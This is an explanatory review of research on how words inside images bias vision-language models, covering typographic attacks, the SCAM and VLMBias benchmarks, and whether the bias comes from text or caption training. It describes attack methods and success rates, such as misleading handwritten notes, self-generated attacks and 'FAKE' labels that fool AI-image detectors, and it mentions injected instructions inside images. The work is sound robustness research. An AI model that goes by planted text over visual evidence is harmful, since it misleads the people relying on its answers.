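# Words Inside Images as a Source of Bias in Vision-Language Models, and Whether the Bias Comes from the Text Corpus

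## What does it mean for words in an image to bias a model?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a written prompt and generates a text answer. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about what a picture shows. Many pictures contain writing, such as shop signs, product labels and handwritten notes. A useful VLM has to read that writing, but the writing can also change its answer to a question about something else in the picture.

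A model is shown a photograph of a clock beside a note with the handwritten word "taxi" and asked what the object is. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) report one model's scores for this picture as 87.6% for "taxi" and 12.4% for "clock" in *SCAM*, a collection of 1,162 photographs of this kind. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked VLMs to count features in pictures such as one of a sports shoe with four stripes, where the Adidas design has three. The models did worse when a title, such as "Adidas" for the shoe, was added in a strip above the picture. The researchers took this drop as confirmation of a bias "learned from the text corpus". The drop alone does not establish that conclusion, for reasons that begin with how a VLM handles an image.

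### How an image becomes an answer

Suppose the image is the four-striped shoe and the question is "How many stripes are there on this shoe?" The VLM first passes the image through its vision encoder, which cuts it into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that cuts an image of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 patches, each 16 pixels wide. A stripe may run through several patches, and one patch may hold pieces of two stripes.

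A small network, the projector, then converts the patch vectors into the format that the language backbone accepts. The backbone is the language model inside the VLM. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the projector also merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one, as the Qwen Team (2025) explain in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, so 256 vectors would become 64. The backbone receives these vectors together with the vectors for the question. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole path in what amounts to one line:

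p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

Here x is the image, q is the question, E is the encoder, P is the projector, and emb(q) is the sequence of vectors for the typed question. The semicolon joins the two sequences end to end. The backbone f gives a probability to each possible answer a, and it handles the projected patches exactly as if they were words in the prompt.

When the model answers, the probabilities it gives "3" and "4" depend on both the image patches and the backbone's weights, with nothing to keep the two influences separate. The patches carry evidence about this particular shoe, and the weights hold what the model learned in training about shoes, stripes and brands.

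The second contribution is the prior, which is how likely the model rates each answer before it processes the image, based on its training. Lee and colleagues estimate it by removing the image and asking the same question. They attached a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a large language model without vision, and tested the system on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures. It answered 71.4% correctly with the pictures and 63.6% without them, while guessing would give 26.4%. Some of the score without pictures presumably comes from clues in the wording of the questions, but a model can still score well with little help from the image.

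The scores for the clock came from a CLIP-type model, a different kind of model that generates no text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP as a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. Each training step takes N image-text pairs (N was 32,768) and computes the cosine similarity between every image's vector and every text's vector. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N matching pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones.

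To name an object, a user supplies candidate labels, for instance "a photo of a clock" and "a photo of a taxi". The model computes the similarity s between the image vector and each label vector, multiplies it by a scaling factor k, and converts the results into shares that add up to one:

p(taxi) = e^(k·s_taxi) / (e^(k·s_clock) + e^(k·s_taxi))

Radford and colleagues had the model learn the scaling factor k during training but capped it at 100. At that cap, a split of 87.6 to 12.4 means the two labels differ by about 0.02 in cosine similarity to the image. A slight shift in the image vector can therefore produce a lopsided percentage, and that percentage compares only the labels supplied.

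Developers reuse the image encoders of CLIP-type models in VLMs, so a VLM could inherit an encoder's tendency to give weight to written words. The Qwen Team, for example, started from SigLIP 2, a CLIP-type model, and trained it further. SigLIP 2 is trained to decide separately whether each image and text match, rather than to pick out the matching pairs in a batch as CLIP is, and it has other training objectives such as captioning. Terminology varies across papers. Westerhoff and colleagues call CLIP-type models "VLMs" and models that write answers "LVLMs", for large vision-language models.

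### Words as pixels and words as tokens

The word "Adidas" can reach the backbone through the prompt or through the image. When a user types it into the prompt, the model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a fixed vector for each. When it appears in the image, the encoder has to recover it from shapes spread over several patches, and the resulting vectors depend on the word's font, size and surroundings.

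Models can respond differently to the same words when they are typed and when they appear in an image. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven VLMs the same questions as typed text and as pictures of text. On a set of school mathematics problems, one of the Qwen3-VL models scored 93.56% with typed questions and 30.71% with pictures of them, while GPT-5.2 did about equally well both ways. Changing the font alone moved accuracy by up to 47 percentage points. Accuracy fell on pictured questions mainly because the models wrote much shorter answers and skipped the working, not because they misread the text. This effect may be small in a test with a labelled shoe, where the model sees a photograph whether the name is in the image or the prompt. But a title in the image is still not equivalent to the same name in the prompt, and a difference between their effects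 could come from the lettering.

What the words mean also matters. A false label names a wrong answer, so a model that outputs "taxi" for the clock has repeated a word in the image. Researchers call placing such words in an image a typographic attack. A subject label, such as "Adidas", correctly names what the picture shows but does not state an answer to the question. The numeral 3 appears nowhere in the image, so the model must supply the three in its wrong count from its training. Text in an image can also be an instruction, such as to ignore the user's question, which is a security problem with its own literature.

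Giving too much weight to written words would be enough to explain the taxi case. The shoe case also requires a stored association between the brand and the number three, and it is harder to establish where that association came from.

### Which training data could carry the bias

One possible source of the bias is the text-only corpus on which developers first train the language backbone. That corpus may well contain sentences saying that the Adidas logo has three stripes. The backbone could learn this fact and later apply it to a picture.

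Another is the image-caption corpus, which pairs images from the web with the text around them. Much of this text is alt-text, the short description a web page attaches to an image. Tschannen and colleagues trained SigLIP 2 on a dataset with 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages. Radford and colleagues found that this sort of training taught CLIP to read words in images as well as recognise objects and actions.

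Later tuning is a third possible source of the bias. Developers train VLMs on questions about images and on transcription tasks, in which the correct response is to copy out the writing. Two of the nine categories in *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025), an open collection of 24 million samples, consist of reading text in images or answering questions about it. The Qwen Team collected about 30 million text-reading samples and synthesised about as many again in additional languages. It seems plausible that this training teaches a model to give written words weight in other tasks too, though neither team tested this.

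In practice, these sources are not fully separate. The Qwen Team used an earlier VLM to rewrite web captions, drawing on the original text, and replaced sparse captions of animals, vehicles and other familiar things with descriptions generated by a language model. Facts learned from text could enter the caption data this way. Lee and colleagues note that in most current VLMs, the encoder and backbone are also updated together on image data. The finished backbone has therefore learned from captions as well as plain text.

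The order of training also makes it harder to tell whether a bias comes from the text corpus. In late fusion, developers train the backbone on text and add images afterwards; in early fusion, they mix the two from the start. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from researchers at Meta and Oxford, describes a shift in the field towards early fusion. In its experiments, models that were trained on images late relied more on their language priors, an effect the paper calls "vision laziness". That would fit a text-corpus explanation for late-fusion models, but early-fusion models have no separate text-only stage to trace a bias to.

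Some evidence suggests that text-only and caption data affect models differently. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) measured how much each kind of data improves a model's prediction of captions. One token of plain text helped about as much as 0.013 of a caption token, so long training on text made almost no difference. This figure is an average over all captions, from experiments mainly on a small model, and it can't show where a model learned a particular fact about a brand. Still, it suggests that treating the two corpora as a single source is risky.

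The phrase "the text corpus" can be read in more than one way. Vo and colleagues first write that language models memorise visual facts, such as the number of stripes on the US flag, from a "text-only" corpus. In the next sentence they suggest that VLMs, including early-fusion models trained on a mixture of text and images, may inherit biases from "the text corpus". Later they attribute knowledge of how many legs animals have to both textual and image data.

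Read narrowly, the claim that the bias comes from the text corpus means that the model learned from sentences alone that Adidas has three stripes. Read widely, the claim also counts captions as text, and captions come with pictures. A model could then learn from many captioned photographs that the word "Adidas" goes with three visible stripes, without ever seeing a sentence that gives the number. Only the narrow reading is specifically about language training, and supporting it requires evidence that rules out learning from captioned pictures.

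### Telling bias from bad counting

In the sense that an experiment can test, words bias a model when adding them to an otherwise unchanged picture moves the model's answers towards a particular wrong answer predictable from the words. That answer is "taxi" for the note and "3" for the title.

The second prediction can be tested only with a counterfactual image, which shows a familiar thing with one well-known feature changed, such as a dog with five legs or the four-striped shoe. An ordinary Adidas shoe can't test it because counting the stripes and remembering the usual number lead to the same answer.

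Vo and colleagues report two measures on counterfactual images. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the picture. Bias rate is the share that match the usual fact instead. Take ten pictures of four-striped shoes and two imaginary models, with two possible results for model A once the title is there:

| | Answers "4" | Answers "3" | Other answers | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
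| Model A, no title | 2 | 7 | 1 | 20% | 70% |
| Model B, no title | 2 | 2 | 6 | 20% | 20% |
| Model A with title, first possibility | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10% | 80% |
| Model A with title, second possibility | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 70% |

Without the title, A and B are equally inaccurate, but B's mistakes scatter and A's gather on the number that Adidas uses. With the title, A loses one correct answer in either case. In the first possibility that answer has gone to "3", as a bias predicts. In the second it has gone elsewhere, and the title may only have disturbed the counting. Accuracy cannot tell these apart. (With ten pictures, of course, a change of one answer could also be chance.)

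A high bias rate is better evidence of bias than low accuracy, but it can also result from miscounting. Vo and colleagues usually changed a feature by one, such as by adding a leg or a stripe, so a model that miscounts by one will often give the usual number even if it has never encountered the brand. They say that the measure "partially" helps to separate bias from an inability to count.

A model can miscount even when no remembered fact misleads it. In one test, a small open VLM called LLaVA-OneVision had to tell four plain rectangles from five, a task where it had no well-known number to recall. It was right 65.52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so about a third of its answers were plain miscounts.

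Vo and colleagues also tested their five main VLMs on unaltered pictures, and all five scored 100%. This shows that the models recognise the subjects and know the usual facts, but not that they can count, because a model that recognises an Adidas shoe and answers "3" from memory would also score 100%.

The bias rate is simpler to calculate for the clock and its note, because Westerhoff and colleagues give a VLM only two options, the object and the word on the note. Every wrong choice is therefore the written word, so the bias rate gives no information beyond accuracy. Measuring the word's effect also requires the error rate without it, so they made a second version of each photograph with the writing covered.

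## How far do misleading words in an image change the answer?

Researchers at OpenAI noticed that written words could mislead CLIP soon after they built it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that it was learning to read. They studied individual neurons in CLIP's image encoder and found that many responded to one subject in several forms. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the word "spider". If writing alone could activate such a neuron, it might also change the label CLIP gave to an object. In the best-known demonstration, reported by The Decoder, CLIP recognised an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod.

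Goh and colleagues pasted a word eight times onto photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The top label for one picture of a chihuahua changed from "Chihuahua", at 17.5%, to "pizza", at 83.7%, when "pizza" was written over it. In a test on 1,000 photographs, the word "trash" moved 95.4% of them into the class "waste container", and a string of dollar signs moved 36.4% into "piggy bank". The lettering changed only about 7 or 8% of the pixels. An ordinary word would probably have less effect, because the team had searched for words that worked well.

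People have trouble with mismatched words too. In the Stroop effect, they take longer to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. CLIP cannot take longer on a harder picture, and it made many errors on pictures of the same kind.

Researchers have since found this weakness in many other CLIP-type models and in VLMs from several companies, so it is not peculiar to CLIP. Goh and colleagues had written that the attacks "only work for models with multimodal neurons", and OpenAI believed that earlier systems had not shown the problem. The newer models also learn from images and text together, so the later results are compatible with the idea that joint training causes the weakness.

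*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests beyond naming objects. Its 20,000 pictures came with questions about objects, colours, quantities and everyday knowledge, and each picture had a wrong answer printed on it. The performance of LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two early open VLMs, fell by an average of 42.07%. In the counting task, the printed text was a wrong number, so a model could go wrong by copying it.

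### Photographs with handwritten notes

Most of these tests used lettering that researchers added by computer. SCAM instead uses photographs that nine people took with their phones in homes, shops and streets. Each shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words, from "knife" and "honey" to traffic terms such as "no left turn". The largest earlier collection of this kind had 100 objects and 100 words.

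Westerhoff and colleagues made the version without writing by painting over each note in the note's colour. For the third version, they typed the word back onto the note in a standard font and in the colour of the original ink. The scene is the same in all three versions. VLMs choose between the object and the word on the note, and CLIP-type models score the same two labels.

Across 99 CLIP-type models, the handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points and the typed ones by 36. The drop varied widely between models. One of OpenAI's original CLIP models fell from 99.22% to 33.85%, while a multilingual SigLIP model fell only from 99.40% to 89.66%. Thirteen models hardly changed, but they recognised only 73% to 91% of the objects even with the notes covered, and they may never have learned to read well enough for the words to mislead them.

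The results for VLMs were as follows. The number after some names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values learned in training.

| Model | Accuracy, note covered (%) | Accuracy, handwritten word (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.48 | 96.82 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31 | 91.13 | 8.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.23 | 88.12 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.40 | 84.68 | 14.7 |
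| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.88 | 71.01 | 27.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 98.97 | 84.85 | 14.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.88 | 58.00 | 40.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.50 | 58.43 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.42 | 81.67 | 15.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.14 | 52.02 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.24 | 58.05 | 39.2 |

Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open models, correctly chose the object in about 1,152 of the 1,162 photographs when the notes were covered. When the words were visible, it did so in only about 604, roughly 550 fewer.

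A model guessing at random would also score about 50%, so the 52% score alone doesn't show whether the word determined the answer in about half the photographs or confused the model into guessing. Other results make guessing less likely. A LLaVA model with a Llama 3 backbone scored 39.50%, and the CLIP model mentioned above scored 33.85%. Guessing would not produce scores so far below half on more than a thousand photographs, so the words must have drawn those models towards the wrong option.

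At the other end of the table, GPT-4o's drop looks negligible, but its errors rose from 6 photographs to 37.

The largest model in each family did best, but larger models did not always do better than smaller ones. Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than the much smaller LLaVA 34B, and Gemma 3 12B did worse than Gemma 3 4B, although the 12B model recognised more objects when the notes were covered. With typed words, both Gemma models scored 64.80%. Perhaps the 12B model is better at reading handwriting and so more easily misled by it, but Westerhoff and colleagues did not test this.

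The typed words were a reasonable substitute for handwriting on average, but less so for individual pictures. By the team's counts, an average VLM gave the same answer to the typed and handwritten versions of about 81% of the photographs, and a different answer for the rest.

### A model has to read the word first

Some models seem to resist misleading words because they read poorly. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024) tested four VLMs on pictures of pets, cars, flowers, aircraft and food. Each picture had a wrong class name in a white strip above and below it. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 60.2% to 26.8%. MiniGPT-4, which is known to be weak at reading text, fell only from 27.7% to 25.6%, but it had few correct answers to lose, so the small drop doesn't show that it is robust.

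Newer models read very well, but they do not always read what a person would. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images for *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, each with two phrases in the same place. Thin, sharp outlines spell one phrase, such as "SORRY ROBOT", and soft shading spells the other, such as "HAPPY HUMAN". Ten volunteers read both phrases correctly in 96.0% of the images at 512 by 512 pixels.

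The researchers gave the same images to six recent models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. When asked only to transcribe the text, the models read the outlined phrase in 80.3% to 98.7% of cases and never got the shaded phrase fully right. A second prompt explained that there were two layers and told the models to ignore the outlines and read the shading, but no model got more than 1% of the shaded phrases right. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave almost two phrases per image with this prompt, so it was mostly adding a wrong second phrase.

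When the researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the models read 93.7% to 100% of the shaded phrases, so the shading was not too faint for them. Sharp lettering seems to stop these models from reading softer lettering in the same place. The study tested only transcription, with one style of lettering, so it does not measure how much either phrase would bias an answer about something else. But it does mean that a person checking a picture for misleading text may notice different words from the ones the model reads, and that resizing the picture can change which words the model reads.

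### Which words work best

SCAM deliberately uses words unrelated to the objects, which makes the test clean but probably understates the effect of a carefully chosen word. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) pasted each of 579 one-word class names onto 30,940 pictures that a CLIP-type model had classified correctly. Some words caused the model to switch to the class they named for fewer than 5% of the pictures, and others for more than 20%. Both weak and strong words succeeded more often when the word's vector was close to that of the original picture.

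This is unsurprising given how a CLIP-type model scores labels, because the same shift in similarity changes the answer only if the wrong label was already close to the right one. In an invented example, a picture of a clock has a cosine similarity of 0.30 to "clock", 0.26 to "watch" and 0.20 to "taxi", and writing a word on the picture raises the similarity to that word by 0.06 and lowers the similarity to "clock" by 0.02. If the word is "taxi", "clock" still leads with 0.28, against 0.26 for each of the other two labels, and gets 79% of the score at CLIP's maximum scaling factor of 100. If the word is "watch", it overtakes "clock" by 0.32 to 0.28 and gets 98% of the score.

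Things that are close in the model's vectors are not always close in meaning. For a dragonfly, Wang and colleagues' method picked the name of a butterfly, another insect, as the misleading word. For a pizza, it picked "sidewinder", a snake, and the attack still worked.

Words chosen this way also worked on InstructBLIP, although the researchers had computed the similarities with a different model. With two answer options, random words lowered its accuracy from 0.62 to 0.49, and similar words from 0.63 to 0.39. Guessing would give about 0.50, so the drop to 0.39 is better evidence that the model was following the words.

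The choice of word can change how much accuracy a model loses. In a test by Qraitem and colleagues, GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI, scored 72.7% without added text, 66.0% with a random class name, and 38.9% when the researchers used CLIP's encoder to pick a similar-looking class, such as another make of car. Its accuracy fell to 31.8% when they had GPT-4V write attacks against itself, each naming a wrong class and adding a sentence to make it plausible. The sentence had to fit the picture, since one borrowed from another picture had almost no more effect on GPT-4V than the class name alone.

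More visible words also mislead models more. Westerhoff and colleagues found that CLIP-type models became less accurate as the note took up more of the photograph, and Cheng and colleagues found that larger and more opaque lettering distracted VLMs more. Position may matter less. In *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) tried six positions along the top and bottom of the picture, and the attack's average success rate stayed between 34% and 38%.

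As long as the text remains legible, its meaning seems to matter more than its appearance. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) altered only the misleading text in 600 pictures. Before these changes, two VLMs averaged 57.08% accuracy, compared with 88.92% on the original pictures without the misleading text. Blurring, fading, tilting or shrinking the text, or changing its font, raised average accuracy to only 64.64%. Changes that altered or removed the meaning raised it to 86.57%. The gap is large, although the comparison is slightly uneven because two of the five changes in the second group removed the text altogether.

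Lu and colleagues then varied what the words were about. A word was most misleading when it was a false answer of the kind the question asked for, such as a wrong colour when the question was about colour. Words that described something else in the picture had little effect, about the same as words unrelated to the picture. By this account, "taxi" misleads because the question asks what the object is, and the same note would matter much less if the question were about the clock's colour. "Adidas" is not an answer to a question about the number of stripes, so it would have to mislead in some other way.

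### Does offering the word as an option inflate the effect?

SCAM's two-option question may well exaggerate the problem. The prompt contains "taxi", so the model receives the word in the text as well as in the image. A model that is unsure also has no other wrong answer to choose. For a CLIP-type model, neither "a photo of a clock" nor "a photo of a taxi" fully describes a clock beside a note with the word "taxi" on it. Cheng and colleagues gave CLIP fuller labels, such as an image of a cat with the word "dog" written on it, and found that it could then avoid the mistake almost entirely. Some of the errors therefore reflect poor labels rather than an inability to distinguish the object from the writing.

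Still, the effect does not depend on having only two options. Goh and colleagues' classifier had 1,000 classes, and "trash" moved nearly every picture into one of them, though the word was hand-picked and repeated eight times. Wang and colleagues used the full set of ImageNet classes for their CLIP-type model and found that added words often pushed pictures into a third class that was neither the object nor the word. (They used two options for InstructBLIP because it could not handle a longer list.) SCAM offers only two options, so it cannot record errors that fall into a third class. Its options also make the underlying task very simple, since a clock is easy to tell from a taxi.

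The most useful evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who removed the answer options. They asked two VLMs 1,810 questions about pictures from SCAM and from SceneTAP, a collection whose misleading text is designed to fit the scene. Replacing the misleading text with irrelevant words raised accuracy by 8.40 points for one model and 6.02 for the other, bringing both close to their scores on clean pictures. Misleading words evidently affect accuracy even when the model has to produce its own answer.

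When the same two models had answer options, a defence built on the same kind of replacement gained 6 to 12 points on SCAM and 18 to 21 points on SceneTAP. The comparison is rough because the pictures and procedures differed, but it suggests that the options make the effect look larger, perhaps up to twice as large, without creating it.

### Results from 2026

Some models now make few errors on SCAM. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, scored 99.1% with the handwritten words. Open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 78.7% to 92.9%, well above the LLaVA and Gemma models of similar size in the earlier test.

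Harder attacks still work. GPT-4.1 mini scored only 54.8% on Qraitem and colleagues' benchmark, where the wrong answers resemble the right ones. Lu and colleagues' defence raised its score to 76.7%, so the misleading text probably caused at least 21.9 percentage points of its errors. The remaining errors may have occurred because similar breeds or aircraft are hard to tell apart.

Lee, Kim and Lee tested whether more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, could tell real photographs from AI-generated images. They wrote "FAKE" on real photographs and "REAL" on generated ones. As a control, they wrote two random words, such as "piano basket", on the same images. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that each text reversed. Two of the models could either answer directly or reason at length first.

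| Model | Real photo: random words (%) | Real photo: "FAKE" (%) | AI image: random words (%) | AI image: "REAL" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 33 | 4 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 61 | 7 | 37 |
| Qwen3.8, direct | 16 | 42 | 5 | 43 |
| Qwen3.8, reasoning | 25 | 87 | 15 | 69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, direct | 16 | 82 | 2 | 6 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, reasoning | 15 | 77 | 2 | 6 |

Any text added to an image reverses some answers, so random words serve as the control. For GPT-5.4, "FAKE" reversed the answer 26 percentage points more often than random words did, and that difference is attributable to the word's meaning.

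Reasoning raised the attacks' success rate in 42 of 48 comparisons across the study, and the models sometimes cited the misleading text as evidence in their written reasoning. Among three Qwen3.5 models, the larger ones were not more resistant. Writing "FAKE" on a real photograph reversed 57% of the smallest model's correct answers, 90% of the middle one's and 89% of the largest one's.

This is nearly the opposite of what SCAM showed about size, possibly because the task here is harder. A clock is easy to recognize, but without added text GPT-5.4 identified only 49% of the AI images in this test and Claude Sonnet 5 only 42%. When the picture provides so little evidence, giving even modest weight to the writing can change the answer.

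A label about where an image came from is also sometimes true. The most effective text on real photographs was often a made-up file path containing a folder called "fake", which reversed 97% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers and 80% of GPT-5.4's. A person could reasonably take such a path into account, but nobody would take a sticky note as evidence that a clock is a taxi. These results show that recent models can give writing a lot of weight when they are unsure, but not how often the same models would misname the objects in SCAM.

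Correct words changed answers too. Lee, Kim and Lee took 100 images that Veritas++, a VLM built to detect AI-generated images, had misjudged, and wrote the right label on each. Veritas++ then corrected 61 of its answers, compared with 15 when the added words were random.

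## Can a true label push a model towards a wrong answer?

Unlike a subject label such as "Adidas", the correct labels that helped Veritas++ stated the answer to the question. Vo and colleagues tested subject labels with VLMBias, their benchmark of altered pictures. They first measured how models did without any label, and those scores limit how much further a label could lower performance.

### Seven kinds of altered picture

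VLMBias has 464 pictures at three sizes each, for a total of 1,392 images. Image generators produced the animals and logos, and computer code drew most of the rest. The researchers checked the altered pictures by hand and chose settings that would make the task harder. In an early trial, o4-mini could count the four stripes of an altered Adidas logo on a plain white background, so they put the logo on the shoes of athletes playing sport.

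The table gives the average results of five models on each kind of picture.

| Domain | Example of an altered picture | Images | Accuracy (%) | Bias rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | A chicken with three legs | 273 | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Logos | An Audi badge with five rings | 207 | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| Flags | A US flag with 12 stripes | 120 | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess pieces | A starting position with one piece missing | 144 | 26.25 | 67.92 |
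| Game boards | A Sudoku grid with one row missing | 84 | 2.26 | 93.45 |
| Optical illusions | Two circles that really do differ in size | 396 | 50.87 | 49.05 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.44 | 43.45 |
| Average of the seven | | | 17.05 | 75.70 |

The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from the first half of 2025. Each model answered two versions of every question, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." Vo and colleagues tried to keep the questions neutral, so they called Nike's swooshes "stylized curves" without naming the brand. All five models had scored 100% on unaltered pictures.

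The averages in the bottom row understate how often the models gave a remembered number, because they include the illusions and the grids. Half of the illusion images are unaltered, and the question allows only "yes" or "no", so a model that always gave the textbook answer, that the two circles are equal, would score 50%. With only two options, as in SCAM, the bias rate also gives no information beyond the accuracy. The grids are new patterns, so no model could remember a number for them. In the other five domains, where a model can recall a well-known number, the average accuracy is only 9.2% and the average bias rate is 87.5%.

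The flags and game boards help to rule out miscounting by one as the main cause of these answers. The researchers added a stripe, star, row or column to half of these pictures and removed one from the other half. A model that always missed one stripe would give the usual number only on the pictures with an extra stripe. For a US flag with 12 stripes, it would answer "11" instead of the usual 13. Its bias rate would be about 50%. The models mostly gave the usual number whether it was too high or too low, with bias rates of 89% on flags and 93% on game boards.

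Poor eyesight, so to speak, probably adds to the problem. The models did much worse on car logos (0.44%) than on shoe logos (17.57%), and a badge takes up less of the picture than the side of a shoe does. But the alterations are easy for people to see. When 78 volunteers looked at the animal pictures, those who had two seconds gave the right number of legs for 93.75% of the altered animals. Those who had only 0.2 seconds were right half the time, and gave the usual number 34% of the time. So people who barely see a picture fall back on what they know too, though much less often than the models did. (The volunteers chose from a list of answers, which made their task slightly easier.)

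The models did badly even with the original picture next to the altered one. When asked whether the two animals had the same number of legs, they answered "no" in only 11.76% of cases, whereas guessing would give 50%. A later benchmark, *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), found more mixed results with such pairs. A second picture often helped models with counting, but some models hardly improved and some followed their priors more. Models followed their priors most in counting and fashion.

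A newer model, GPT-5, reached 30.72% on VLMBias. Much of the improvement came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.72%, compared with 4.76% on animals.

### Adding the name above the picture

For their main test of written names, Vo and colleagues added a strip with the subject's name, such as "Adidas" or "Ebbinghaus illusion", to the top of each image. They left the rest of the image unchanged and asked the same questions.

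| Model | Accuracy without the name (%) | Accuracy with the name (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02 | 12.04 | 3.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16.59 | 13.78 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.88 | 11.21 | 2.67 |
| o3 | 18.50 | 12.09 | 6.41 |
| o4-mini | 20.25 | 13.69 | 6.56 |
| Average | 17.05 | 12.56 | 4.49 |

All five models became less accurate, and together they lost about a quarter of their correct answers.

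The presumed explanation is that the model reads "Adidas" in the strip and links the name to the fact that the Adidas logo has three stripes. This fact would then outweigh the four stripes in the picture, so the model answers "3".

Vo and colleagues take this drop to confirm that the model learned a bias from the text corpus, although elsewhere in the paper they write only that the effect of text in an image "suggests" this origin. They do not spell out the argument, but it seems to be that a written name can affect a count only through what the model has learned about that name, and that the model learned this from text. The first claim is reasonable, but the second leaves out image captions as a possible source.

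The evidence for the presumed steps is also incomplete. Vo and colleagues report only average accuracy for this experiment, without bias rates or a breakdown by domain, so their results don't show whether the models switched from correct answers to the usual numbers or whether the title only disturbed their counting. Disturbance is a real possibility, because random words reversed between 2% and 25% of correct answers in Lee, Kim and Lee's test, and the VLMBias experiment had no strip with an irrelevant word for comparison.

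The title strip also makes the image taller, so a model that scales every image to a fixed size would receive a slightly smaller picture. This probably matters little, because shrinking the images from 1,152 to 384 pixels lowered average accuracy by only 2.85 points, and the strip would shrink the picture far less.

When the name was added, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer, lost 5.7 points on average, and the other two models lost 2.7. The gap between the best and worst of the five models narrowed from 6.4 points to 2.6.

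This difference may come from the chess boards. Without the name, o3 and o4-mini counted pieces correctly in 43% and 44% of cases, and Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 in only 9%, so the reasoning models had many more correct answers to lose there. The title experiment has no results by domain that could settle this, but a second experiment does.

### Putting the name in the question

In that second experiment, Vo and colleagues kept the images unchanged and added the name to the question. "The left shoe" became "the left Nike shoe", and "this puzzle" became "this Sudoku puzzle". They tested only Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini, the best model of each kind.

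Sonnet 3.7 lost 2.41 points of accuracy with the name in the question and 2.81 with the name in the image. o4-mini lost 7.09 points with the name in the question and 6.56 with it in the image. The two losses differ by about half a point for each model, in opposite directions. These differences are no larger than chance would produce, since accuracy typically varied by about 0.4 points for Sonnet 3.7 and 0.7 for o4-mini across five runs of the original benchmark.

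These results give no sign that a name influences the models more when it is printed in a picture than when it is typed as text. They also make it less likely that the strip caused errors by interfering with the models' vision, since a typed name leaves the picture unchanged. The averages could still match by coincidence, because nobody can check whether the name affected the same pictures in both cases.

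o4-mini also went from 3.7 points ahead of Sonnet 3.7 on the neutral questions to one point behind on the questions with typed names. Longer reasoning did not prevent this. Perhaps a model that reasons in words is more likely to write down what it knows about a named subject before it counts, but the experiment does not show this.

The researchers did report bias rates for this experiment, and the average rose by 5.32 points. The breakdown by domain, averaged over the two models, is more informative.

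| Domain | Accuracy, neutral question (%) | Accuracy, question with name (%) | Change (points) | Change in bias rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Logos | 6.01 | 5.03 | −0.98 | −0.49 |
| Flags | 14.17 | 7.50 | −6.67 | +6.67 |
| Chess pieces | 26.56 | 9.03 | −17.53 | +21.53 |
| Game boards | 3.27 | 0.89 | −2.38 | +3.87 |
| Optical illusions | 52.78 | 49.94 | −2.84 | +1.58 |
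| Patterned grids | 26.04 | 23.21 | −2.83 | +4.17 |
| Average | 18.42 | 13.67 | −4.75 | +5.32 |

More than half of the average drop comes from chess pieces. The average drop over the other six domains is 2.6 points. The change for o4-mini was especially large. Of its 288 answers about chess pieces, 127 were correct with the neutral question and only 45 with the name, while answers giving the usual count rose by about as much, from 156 to 243.

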